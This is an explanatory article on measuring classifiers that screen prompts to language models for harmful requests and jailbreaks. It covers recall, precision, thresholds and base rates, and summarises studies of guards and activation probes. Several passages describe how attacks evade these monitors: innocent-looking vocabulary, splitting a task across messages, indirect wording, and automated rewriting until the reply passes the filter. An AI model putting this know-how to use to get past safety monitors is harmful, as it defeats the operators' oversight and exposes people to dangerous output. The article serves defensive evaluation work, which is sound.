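# Choosing metrics for classifiers that detect harmful prompts and jailbreaks

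## What does a harmful-prompt classifier decide, and how are its errors counted?

A harmful-prompt classifier is a program that screens the requests people send to an AI model and flags the ones the operator wants to stop. Researchers also call these classifiers guards, guardrails or monitors. They usually protect large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some harmful prompts ask directly for something dangerous, such as instructions to build a weapon. Others are jailbreaks, which are worded to make the model answer a request its safeguards should have stopped.

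Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals are part of the text the model generates. A classifier is a separate check. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier for prompts, describes this check as evaluating prompts or responses against a written safety policy instead of relying only on the model's trained behaviour. Developers add it because trained refusals sometimes fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) justifies Google DeepMind's monitoring by arguing that current training techniques do not make refusals robust enough.

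An attacker therefore has to get past both the classifier and the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model still produces harmful content. Suppose testers send 1,000 jailbreaks, the classifier misses 100 of them, and the model refuses 60 of those 100. Forty attacks succeed, so the attack success rate is 4%, but the classifier's own miss rate is 10%. Reporting only the 4% as a measure of the classifier would count the model's 60 refusals as the classifier's successes.

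### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier, such as *HaloGuard 1.0*, reads the prompt before the model generates anything. An output classifier, such as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), reads the model's response. Each reads only half of the conversation, which attackers have exploited. Testers at Anthropic got Claude to disguise its answers in innocent vocabulary that made sense only alongside the question.

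*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the response alongside the prompt in small batches as the model writes it. Human testers found 2 serious breaches of this system in 226,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for an older pair of separate input and output classifiers. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four breaches, so the comparison depends on very few breaches. The exchange classifier also used about 50% more compute.

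What counts as a test item depends on the classifier's position. It is a prompt for an input classifier and a prompt together with its reply for an exchange classifier. A harmful prompt that gets a harmless reply may deserve a different label for an exchange classifier.

A system can respond to a flag without refusing the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and additional review as possible consequences. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

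### Three kinds of classifier

Most published guards are text classifiers made by fine-tuning an existing language model on prompts that people or other models have labelled as safe or unsafe. *Opir* (2026) traces this pattern to Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, and finds that its successors also generate a structured verdict as text, usually with the policy included in their instructions. The verdict can be as short as one word, "safe" or "unsafe", as *TRACE* (2026) notes of the Llama Guard series. *GLiGuard* (2026), by contrast, is a small model that assigns labels in a single pass without generating text, and it scores competitively with guards 23 to 90 times its size.

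A second approach is to give a general language model the policy and ask it for a judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models built for this. The developer supplies a policy and the content to classify, and the model gives a reasoned conclusion that the developer can inspect. OpenAI contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and learn it indirectly from thousands of labelled examples. With the gpt-oss-safeguard models, developers can change the policy by editing its text, without retraining. However, this approach takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

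Probes work differently, because they never process the prompt as text. While a language model handles a prompt, it computes long lists of internal numbers, known as activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages over the prompt:

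$$s = \sigma\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A short harmful passage in a long prompt can have little effect on that average, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text. Probes need very little extra computation because the protected model has already produced the activations, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

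Operators combine these kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cybersecurity use and passes whatever it flags to a trained language-model classifier. The verdicts of both determine whether to block. The error rates of such a cascade depend heavily on which decision is scored. In a month of traffic to an earlier Claude model, the first-stage probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, while the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Counting every escalation as a block would overstate refusals about a hundredfold.

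### From a score to a decision

A probe produces a score, and so do many text classifiers. To turn the score into a decision the operator picks a threshold $\tau$ and applies one rule:

$$\text{flag the prompt if } s > \tau$$

Take three prompts with scores of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.97. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of them and a threshold of 0.9 flags one. Nothing about the classifier has changed between the two settings. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, some on harmful prompts and some on benign ones, so a lower threshold never catches fewer attacks and never disturbs fewer legitimate users. Each threshold yields one pair of rates, the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of benign prompts flagged, and that pair is an operating point. (A separate measure, AUROC, summarises all thresholds at once as the probability that a random harmful prompt outscores a random benign one.)

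Researchers who compare classifiers usually fix one of the two error rates first. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how well the classifiers stopped attacks. Without such a step, one classifier can look better at catching attacks merely because its threshold is lower.

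A language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to adjust. The prompted Gemini classifiers in the study by Kramár and colleagues return a decision directly, so each has a single operating point. Changing that point requires rewriting the instructions, which has less predictable results than moving a threshold. If the evaluator can read the probability that the model assigned to the word "unsafe", that probability can serve as a score.

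Anthropic deliberately set Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were likely benign, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, and Anthropic treats its size as adjustable. The biology classifier was broader still at launch and blocked almost every biology question. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data and retrained it, which cut those flags by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Retraining can reduce both false positives and missed harmful prompts, whereas changing the threshold on the same classifier reduces one but increases the other. A drop in flags alone doesn't show whether both kinds of error fell, because it doesn't measure how many harmful prompts now pass.

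### The four outcomes

To count errors, someone must first label each test prompt as harmful or benign according to the operator's policy. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope and a false negative as in-scope content that the classifier missed. For the later Fable 5.1, it likewise describes false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block.

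Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 covers virology because the same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons. If the classifier flags a vaccine researcher's legitimate virology question, the flag counts as correct under this policy, even though the researcher loses access to the stronger model. Under a looser policy, the same flag would count as an error. Error rates from operators with different policies are therefore not directly comparable.

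Once the prompts are labeled, each one falls into one of four cells. The table shows the counts for an imaginary Classifier A, tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | True positive (TP): 900 | False negative (FN): 100 |
| **Benign prompt** | False positive (FP): 20 | True negative (TN): 980 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. It is also called the true-positive rate or, in medical statistics, sensitivity.

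$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{900}{1000} = 90\%$$

The remainder, here 10%, is the miss rate, also called the false-negative rate. Wang and colleagues measure it on jailbreak attempts and call it the pass guardrail rate.

The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the classifier wrongly flags:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} = \frac{20}{1000} = 2\%$$

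Precision starts from the flags instead of the prompts. It is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{900}{920} = 97.8\%$$

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 20 false positives. The false-positive rate divides them by the number of benign prompts, giving the probability that a legitimate user's prompt is blocked. Precision is the probability that a flagged prompt is a real attack, which matters to the reviewer who opens it.

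Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FN + FP + TN} = \frac{1880}{2000} = 94\%$$

F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{1800}{1920} \approx 0.94$$

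The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so the 980 benign prompts that Classifier A correctly let through do not count toward its score. F1 is still a common main metric in papers on guards, and *GLiGuard* uses it to compare models across nine benchmarks.

### Which numbers depend on the test set's mix

Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false-positive rate only the bottom row. Adding more benign prompts of the same kind therefore leaves recall alone, and it leaves the false-positive rate alone too, because the wrongly flagged prompts grow in step with the total. Precision, accuracy and F1 all draw on both rows. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful prompts in the test set, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

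$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi r + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r + \pi + (1-\pi) f}$$

and $\pi$ appears in every one of them. Here is Classifier A again, with the same threshold and the same behaviour on each type of prompt, on three test sets:

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
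| 1,000 harmful, 9,000 benign | 90% | 2% | 83.3% | 97.2% | 0.87 |
| 1,000 harmful, 1,000 benign | 90% | 2% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 0.94 |
| 9,000 harmful, 1,000 benign | 90% | 2% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 0.95 |

As the share of benign prompts grows, precision and F1 fall while accuracy rises. Accuracy is an average of the classifier's success rates on harmful prompts (90%) and benign prompts (98%), weighted by how common each type is, so it moves towards 98%. Precision falls because false alarms increase while the number of harmful prompts caught stays at 900. It falls much further in ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are usually far rarer than one in ten.

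F1 can mislead badly at the other extreme, when most test prompts are harmful. On the test set with 9,000 harmful prompts, a program that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, which gives it an F1 of 0.947. That is slightly higher than Classifier A's 0.946, even though the program blocks every legitimate user.

The share of malicious prompts varies widely across public test datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) evaluated classifiers on 17 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones, and the mixed sets include one with 30% malicious prompts and another with 95%. On a wholly malicious dataset, any classifier that flags anything has 100% precision, and the false-positive rate is undefined because there are no benign prompts. F1 scores from different datasets therefore cannot sensibly be compared.

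Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set, but they do depend on which prompts it contains. If the 1,000 harmful prompts were replaced with 1,000 better-disguised ones, Classifier A's recall might no longer be 90%.

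## Which harmful prompts should recall be measured on?

Recall is the fraction of harmful prompts that a classifier flags, so it depends on which harmful prompts the evaluator includes. Classifier A flagged 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts. To choose those 1,000, the evaluator had to decide whose rules made a prompt harmful, whether to include jailbreaks, whether to keep attacks that the model would have refused anyway, and whether to count single messages or whole conversations. Any of these choices can change the same classifier's recall by tens of percentage points.

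### Whose policy defines harm

In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories behind Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
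| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis | Allow |

Suppose testers send an imaginary classifier 100 prohibited prompts, 200 high-risk ones, 300 low-risk ones and 400 benign ones. It flags 98, 180, 150 and 8 of them. Its scores depend on where the evaluator draws the line:

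| Prompts counted as harmful | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited only | 98/100 = 98.0% | 338/900 = 37.6% |
| Prohibited and high-risk | 278/300 = 92.7% | 158/700 = 22.6% |
| Prohibited, high-risk and low-risk | 428/600 = 71.3% | 8/400 = 2.0% |
| Prohibited and high-risk, with low-risk prompts left out of the test | 278/300 = 92.7% | 8/400 = 2.0% |

Counting low-risk prompts as harmful instead of benign lowers recall by 21 points and the false-positive rate by nine-tenths. The last row looks best because it excludes the prompts on which the classifier is least consistent. Evaluators can defend excluding those prompts, but only if they disclose that they did so.

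Operators sometimes change which categories of request they block. Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it allowed vulnerability discovery in source code at every access level but kept the other blocks in place. Flagging a request to find vulnerabilities in source code is therefore an error for Fable 5.1, although it was correct for Fable 5. Reusing the old labels would count the new classifier's intended behaviour as misses.

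Labels under the Fable 5 rule also depended on what other models could do, so a request could stop being labeled harmful just because a competitor released a better model.

Some labels depend on facts outside the prompt. Anthropic separates legitimate from harmful high-risk work by who is doing it and with what authorisation, which labellers can rarely confirm from the prompt alone. Labellers also disagree about borderline prompts, even when they apply the same policy. A benchmark can also include prompts outside a classifier's scope. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware, so a public benchmark that mixes fraud with hacking would count requests they were not built to stop as misses.

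### Plain requests, jailbreaks and conversations

Recall on a test set that mixes plain harmful requests with jailbreaks is a weighted average of the recall on each, so it depends on the mix. Reporting the two recalls separately avoids this problem. If a classifier catches 95% of plain requests and 50% of jailbreaks, its overall recall is 90.5% when one prompt in ten is a jailbreak and 72.5% when half are. The gap between recall on plain requests and recall on jailbreaks can be far larger. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 77% of plain harmful prompts but between 1% and 100% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the attack and the model it targeted.

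A jailbreak can also contain a harmless request, such as a question about the history of physics surrounded by text meant to switch off the model's safeguards. That prompt is benign under a policy about dangerous content, but an operator who wants to notice people probing the defences might label it harmful.

Recall also depends on whether the test counts prompts or conversations. Wang and colleagues distinguish guardrails that examine individual tokens, whole prompts or responses, and entire conversations. An attacker can split a dangerous task into several questions that each look innocent. A labeller who sees the questions separately may call none of them harmful, even though the conversation counts as one harmful item.

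Repeated attempts can make recall per conversation much higher than recall per message. Suppose an attacker sends ten harmful messages and the classifier has an independent 30% chance of flagging each one. Recall per message is 30%, but the chance of at least one flag in the conversation is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. The higher figure is useful when the goal is to find abusive accounts, but it is a poor measure of prevention because the model may have given a harmful answer before the first flag. The definition of conversation-level recall should therefore specify how early a flag must come to count.

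For a classifier that reads responses, the natural denominator for recall is the number of harmful responses. Xin and colleagues instead divided by the number of harmful requests, including those that drew a harmless reply. One attack had a success rate of 0% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, so there were essentially no harmful replies to detect. Four of the five filters that read responses correctly flagged none of the replies, which gave them an output detection rate of zero. The fifth flagged 73% of the replies and scored much better.

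### Recall on the requests a model would answer

If the protected model refuses a harmful request, the attacker gets nothing, whether or not a classifier flags the request. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, argues that a miss matters only when the model would have answered. The paper measures how well seven monitors detected those requests.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of each. The versions request the same thing but differ in how openly they state the aim. Two language models checked every rewrite. Two people also checked a sample of 100 requests and judged the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of them, though they often could not tell blunt from direct wording. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request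 as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help.

Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. Softer wording might make a request mild enough that the model is right to answer it, so Karne graded the replies against the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of those, two automated graders both rated at least one reply harmful. Human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 such replies harmful.

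The monitors were four text guards, two probes on Gemma's activations, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts and used the same threshold for all three wordings. The table gives results for indirect wording, except in the last column, which counts requests with at least one wording that passed the monitor and that Gemma answered.

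| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, all 647 | Recall, 307 refused | Recall, 340 answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
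| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. This gap barely shows in AUROC. The attention probe has a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard and catches more of the refused requests, but it catches less than half as many of the answered ones. AUROC stays high because most harmful requests score above most benign ones, even though many of the answered requests score below the threshold.

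The refused and answered requests in the table are different requests, so severity might explain part of the gap. Gemma could be answering the mild ones while the guards flag the serious ones. Karne split the results into eight categories of harm and pooled the four text guards, and the ratio stayed above one in every category, from 1.13 to 1.88. The 344 requests that changed from refused to answered are cleaner evidence because each is compared with itself. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are the least reliable because its scores bunch so close to the maximum that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run. Karne used a majority vote over three runs.

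Lowering the thresholds helped only partly. Even when Karne set them so that the text guards flagged 10% of benign prompts, the guards missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. The choice of benign prompts also mattered. Thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258.

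Combining monitors, so that a flag from either one counts, did little better. With each monitor's threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, the best pair cut the misses from 153 to 108, but it flagged 1.8% of benign prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 at that rate. When Karne limited each pair to flagging 1% of benign prompts in total, no pair beat the best single monitor under the either-one rule. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. All seven monitors together missed 184. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

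Karne attributes the overlap to both the model and the monitors treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of a request, then added that change while the guard processed indirect requests. The text stayed the same, but the flag rate on requests that Gemma answers rose from 26% to 100%. A change computed only from harmless prompts raised it to 96%, while a random change of equal size had no effect. This is one intervention on one guard, but it makes it unlikely that the guard was responding only to what the person wanted.

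If wording is the problem, training might fix it. Karne fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests together with harmless prompts, reset each version's threshold to 1% on WildChat, and tested it on requests left out of its training data. The "alarming words" column shows false positives on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain violent or criminal vocabulary.

| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives, indirect harmless prompts | False positives, alarming words | Mean recall, 24 other benchmarks |
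|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| As above, plus hard benign prompts | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

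When Karne rewrote only the harmful requests, the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as suspicious. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings removed most of that error, but the false positive rate on harmless prompts with alarming words still rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Training on hard benign prompts, the usual remedy, barely reduced these false positives and eliminated the gain on other benchmarks, because those prompts are themselves indirect and labelled safe. Another version added harmless prompts with alarming words in all three wordings and a penalty for changing the scores of harmless prompts. This cut the false positive rate to 4.8% and kept recall on answered requests at 88%, but recall on persuasively worded attacks was 13 points lower than without these additions.

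### The case for counting every harmful prompt

Which harmful prompts get answered depends on the model being protected. Karne repeated the text-guard test with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests, compared with Gemma's 340. The guards' scores did not change, but the ratio of recall on refused prompts to recall on answered prompts fell from 6.4 to 3.4 for Llama Guard 3 and from 1.1 to 1.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer who publishes a guard for use with any model therefore cannot report a single recall on answered prompts that holds for all of them, and an operator who updates the protected model has to measure it again.

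The subset also depends on how many times each request is tried. Karne's rule required one harmful reply in eight tries, but a determined user can keep asking, and a request that Gemma refused eight times might succeed on the ninth. Strong models also leave few answered requests to count. Only 12 blunt requests qualified with Gemma, so Llama Guard 3's 50% recall there means it caught six prompts.

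Flagging a harmful request can be useful even when the model refuses it. Anthropic lists retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among Fable 5's safeguards. Someone who fails ten times before finding wording that works could leave ten flags, which might lead a reviewer to the account before or soon after the attack succeeds. Answered-only recall doesn't count those flags.

These are good reasons to report recall on all harmful prompts, but none of them makes it a good measure of prevention. An operator adding a guard to a known model learns more from recall on the harmful requests that model answers, provided the report names the model, the number of tries and the method of judging replies. Recall on all harmful prompts is better for comparing guards across models and for finding people who misuse them. Reporting both takes little extra work, since Karne's method needs only a few thousand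 model replies and a judge.

### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

A model's own refusals are a crude detector, since they flag some harmful prompts and some benign ones. A monitor that catches fewer harmful prompts than the refusals do, at the same rate of false alarms, is a weak replacement for them. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran this comparison on 15 open models, using 38 monitors that read activations (*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*).

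Mishra and colleagues used a test set of 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, all reworded so that harmful prompts looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. It included 300 harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, which they labelled harmless. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts each monitor caught.

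Latent Guard's recall depended on where it read the activations. It caught 23% of harmful prompts when reading at the end of the user's request. With that reading, it caught fewer than the refusals did in 13 of the 15 models and more in none. It caught 44% when reading at the last position before the reply, and it caught more than the refusals did in 12 models. Llama Guard 3, which is trained separately and reads only text, caught 40%.

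The 44% looks like a clear gain, and a short formula shows where it comes from. Let $q$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, $h_{\text{ref}}$ the monitor's recall on those, and $h_{\text{ans}}$ its recall on the rest. Then

$$\text{gain over refusals} = (1-q)\,h_{\text{ans}} - q\,(1-h_{\text{ref}})$$

With the median values, this is $0.68 \times 0.18 - 0.32 \times 0.06$, or about 10 percentage points. The median of the gains in individual models was 7 points. A monitor can improve on the model's refusals only by catching prompts that were counted as answered. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When they audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been labelled as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Much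 of the apparent gain therefore came from recognising refusals that the list had missed.

The paper also found that every monitor that clearly beat the refusals tracked how likely the particular model was to refuse. When one model refused a prompt and another didn't, the monitor gave the prompt a higher score on the model that refused. Such a monitor takes little compute and gives an early estimate of whether the model will refuse, but it tends to miss the same harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. The monitors that were largely independent of the refusals did no better than the refusals on the full test set.

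Mishra and colleagues agree with Karne on the main point but refine the explanation. They accept that explicit wording could drive both detection and refusal when a monitor reads the end of the request, but they argue that a monitor reading just before the reply picks up the model's planned refusal itself. Their conclusion covers the simple activation monitors they tested. A commercial classifier that compared each prompt with a written definition of harm outperformed both the monitors and the refusals on the same prompts.

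Two evaluators using the same model and the same prompts could get very different denominators for recall if they identify the answered subset differently. In the audit, Karne used a language model to judge whole replies, and human annotators who disagreed with it mostly thought it had counted too few answers. A phrase list counted far too many.

### Attack success through the whole system

Xin and colleagues were more optimistic, suggesting that earlier work had overestimated how well jailbreaks succeed in practice. They tested ten published jailbreak methods on seven models from 2023 and 2024. Their data contained 417 harmful requests and 417 benign requests on matching topics. Six filters checked the prompts, and five of them also checked the replies. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

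"At least one filter" is a generous standard. One of the six, PromptGuard, flagged almost every attack prompt, but also every benign prompt in Xin and colleagues' test of ordinary requests. OpenAI's o3 model, prompted to act as a filter, is better evidence for the finding. No attack got more than 9% of its attempts past it, although it flagged 14% of the benign prompts. Llama Guard flagged only 6% of the benign prompts but let through up to 48% of attempts, depending on the attack and the model. Karne allowed 1% false positives on ordinary conversations. Xin and colleagues used harder benign prompts, so the rates are not directly comparable, but none of their filters had to meet so strict a limit.

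The attacks differed too. Many of the published methods produce conspicuous text, which Xin and colleagues note people can spot by reading it. Karne's indirect requests don't look unusual. A filter can be good at recognising the features of a known jailbreak and still miss a dangerous request written in calm language.

Karne's results suggest that successful attacks are harder to detect, but Xin and colleagues found the reverse for one attack on Mistral-7B, a model with weak safeguards. The attack breaks a request into parts, and Llama Guard flagged 78% of the prompts that succeeded but only 42% of those that failed. This is probably because the failed attacks include useless replies as well as refusals. When an attack scrambles a request, the model may miss the harmful meaning and give a useless reply, and the filter may miss it as well. With Meta's Llama models, which resisted most of the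 attacks, Xin and colleagues found that successful prompts and replies tended to be harder to detect, consistent with Karne's results. Unsuccessful attacks therefore need at least two labels, one for refusals and one for useless answers.

The remaining confusion comes from similar names for different metrics. Wang and colleagues measure attack success with the guardrail in place, whereas Xin and colleagues measure their attack success rate with no filter. The latter also report a pass rate, which is the share of attempts that escape detection in both the prompt and the reply.

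An attack's success rate against the complete system can be no higher than the smaller of the two numbers from Xin and colleagues, its pass rate through the filter and its success rate without one. One attack on GPT-4o had a pass rate of 26% through OpenAI's moderation service but succeeded only 5% of the time without a filter, so at most 5% of attempts could have succeeded against both. Another attack, on Mistral-7B, succeeded 85% of the time without a filter but had a pass rate of 25%, so the filter limited its success to at most 25%.

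Multiplying the two rates is tempting and often wrong. If $a$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers and $r_a$ is the classifier's recall on those, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = a\,(1-r_a)$$

Overall recall $r$ also includes the classifier's recall on refused requests, $r_r$:

$$r = a\,r_a + (1-a)\,r_r$$

Multiplying the model's answer rate by the classifier's overall miss rate gives the attack success rate only if the model and the classifier fail independently. In the test of Karne's attention probe, Gemma answered 52.6% of the indirect requests and the probe missed 55% of all of them, so multiplying predicts that 29% would get through. But the probe's recall on the requests Gemma answered was only 22%, so the actual figure was $0.526 \times 0.78$, or 41%. A developer could also raise $r_r$, the recall on refused requests, by 20 points and report a better overall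 recall without changing the attack success rate.

Attack success rate is the most practical measure for an operator, but it depends on the attacker as well as the defences. In a small follow-up, Xin and colleagues ran an automated attack on Mistral-7B that rewrites its prompt after each failure. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time with no filter and 28.4% with OpenAI's moderation service in place. When they changed the attack to keep rewriting until the reply also passed the filter, its success rate rose to 88.3%, and the average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

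## What does precision mean when harmful prompts are rare?

Classifier A had a precision of 97.8% on its balanced test set, so nearly every flag was correct. If an operator ran it at the same threshold on a service where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, its precision would be 4.3%, and about 22 of every 23 flags would be on legitimate users' prompts. Precision would drop even though the classifier itself was no worse, because precision depends on the base rate, the share of incoming prompts that are harmful. Test sets usually have a much higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic does.

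### Deriving precision from the base rate

Let $H$ mean that a prompt is harmful and $F$ that the classifier flags it. In this notation recall is $P(F \mid H)$, the false-positive rate is $P(F \mid \neg H)$ and precision is $P(H \mid F)$. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{P(H)\,P(F \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(F \mid H) + P(\neg H)\,P(F \mid \neg H)}$$

With $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, this is the precision formula from the first section. It is easier to use as odds:

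$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by $r/f$. For Classifier A, that factor is 0.90/0.02, or 45, on any traffic where those two rates hold. A flag therefore raises the odds from 1:1 to 45:1 on the balanced test set, but only from 1:999 to about 1:22 when one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

Here is what Classifier A does with a million prompts at different base rates:

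| Harmful share | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

Better recall barely helps at the bottom of this table. With one harmful prompt in a thousand, perfect recall would raise precision from 4.3% to 4.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 8.3%. Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate needed for a target precision $p$:

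$$f = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times r \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, Classifier A would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly 1/22 of its actual rate, for half of its flags to be correct. It would need a rate of 0.01% for 90% of its flags to be correct.

### An old problem in computer security

*The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduced the argument to computer security. People commit this fallacy when they judge a positive result by the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare the condition is. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

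Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real even with perfect detection. Axelsson cited studies of operators in power stations and other plants, and expected most people to stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false.

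Because harmful prompts are rare, an operator also learns very little from the absence of an alarm. At one harmful prompt in a thousand, 99.99% of the prompts that Classifier A does not flag are benign, but 99.9% of all prompts are benign before any classification.

Recent evaluations still use test sets with many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of a related kind of detector, which looks for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. In their own tests, one detector had a precision of 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one, despite a fairly good AUROC of 0.879.

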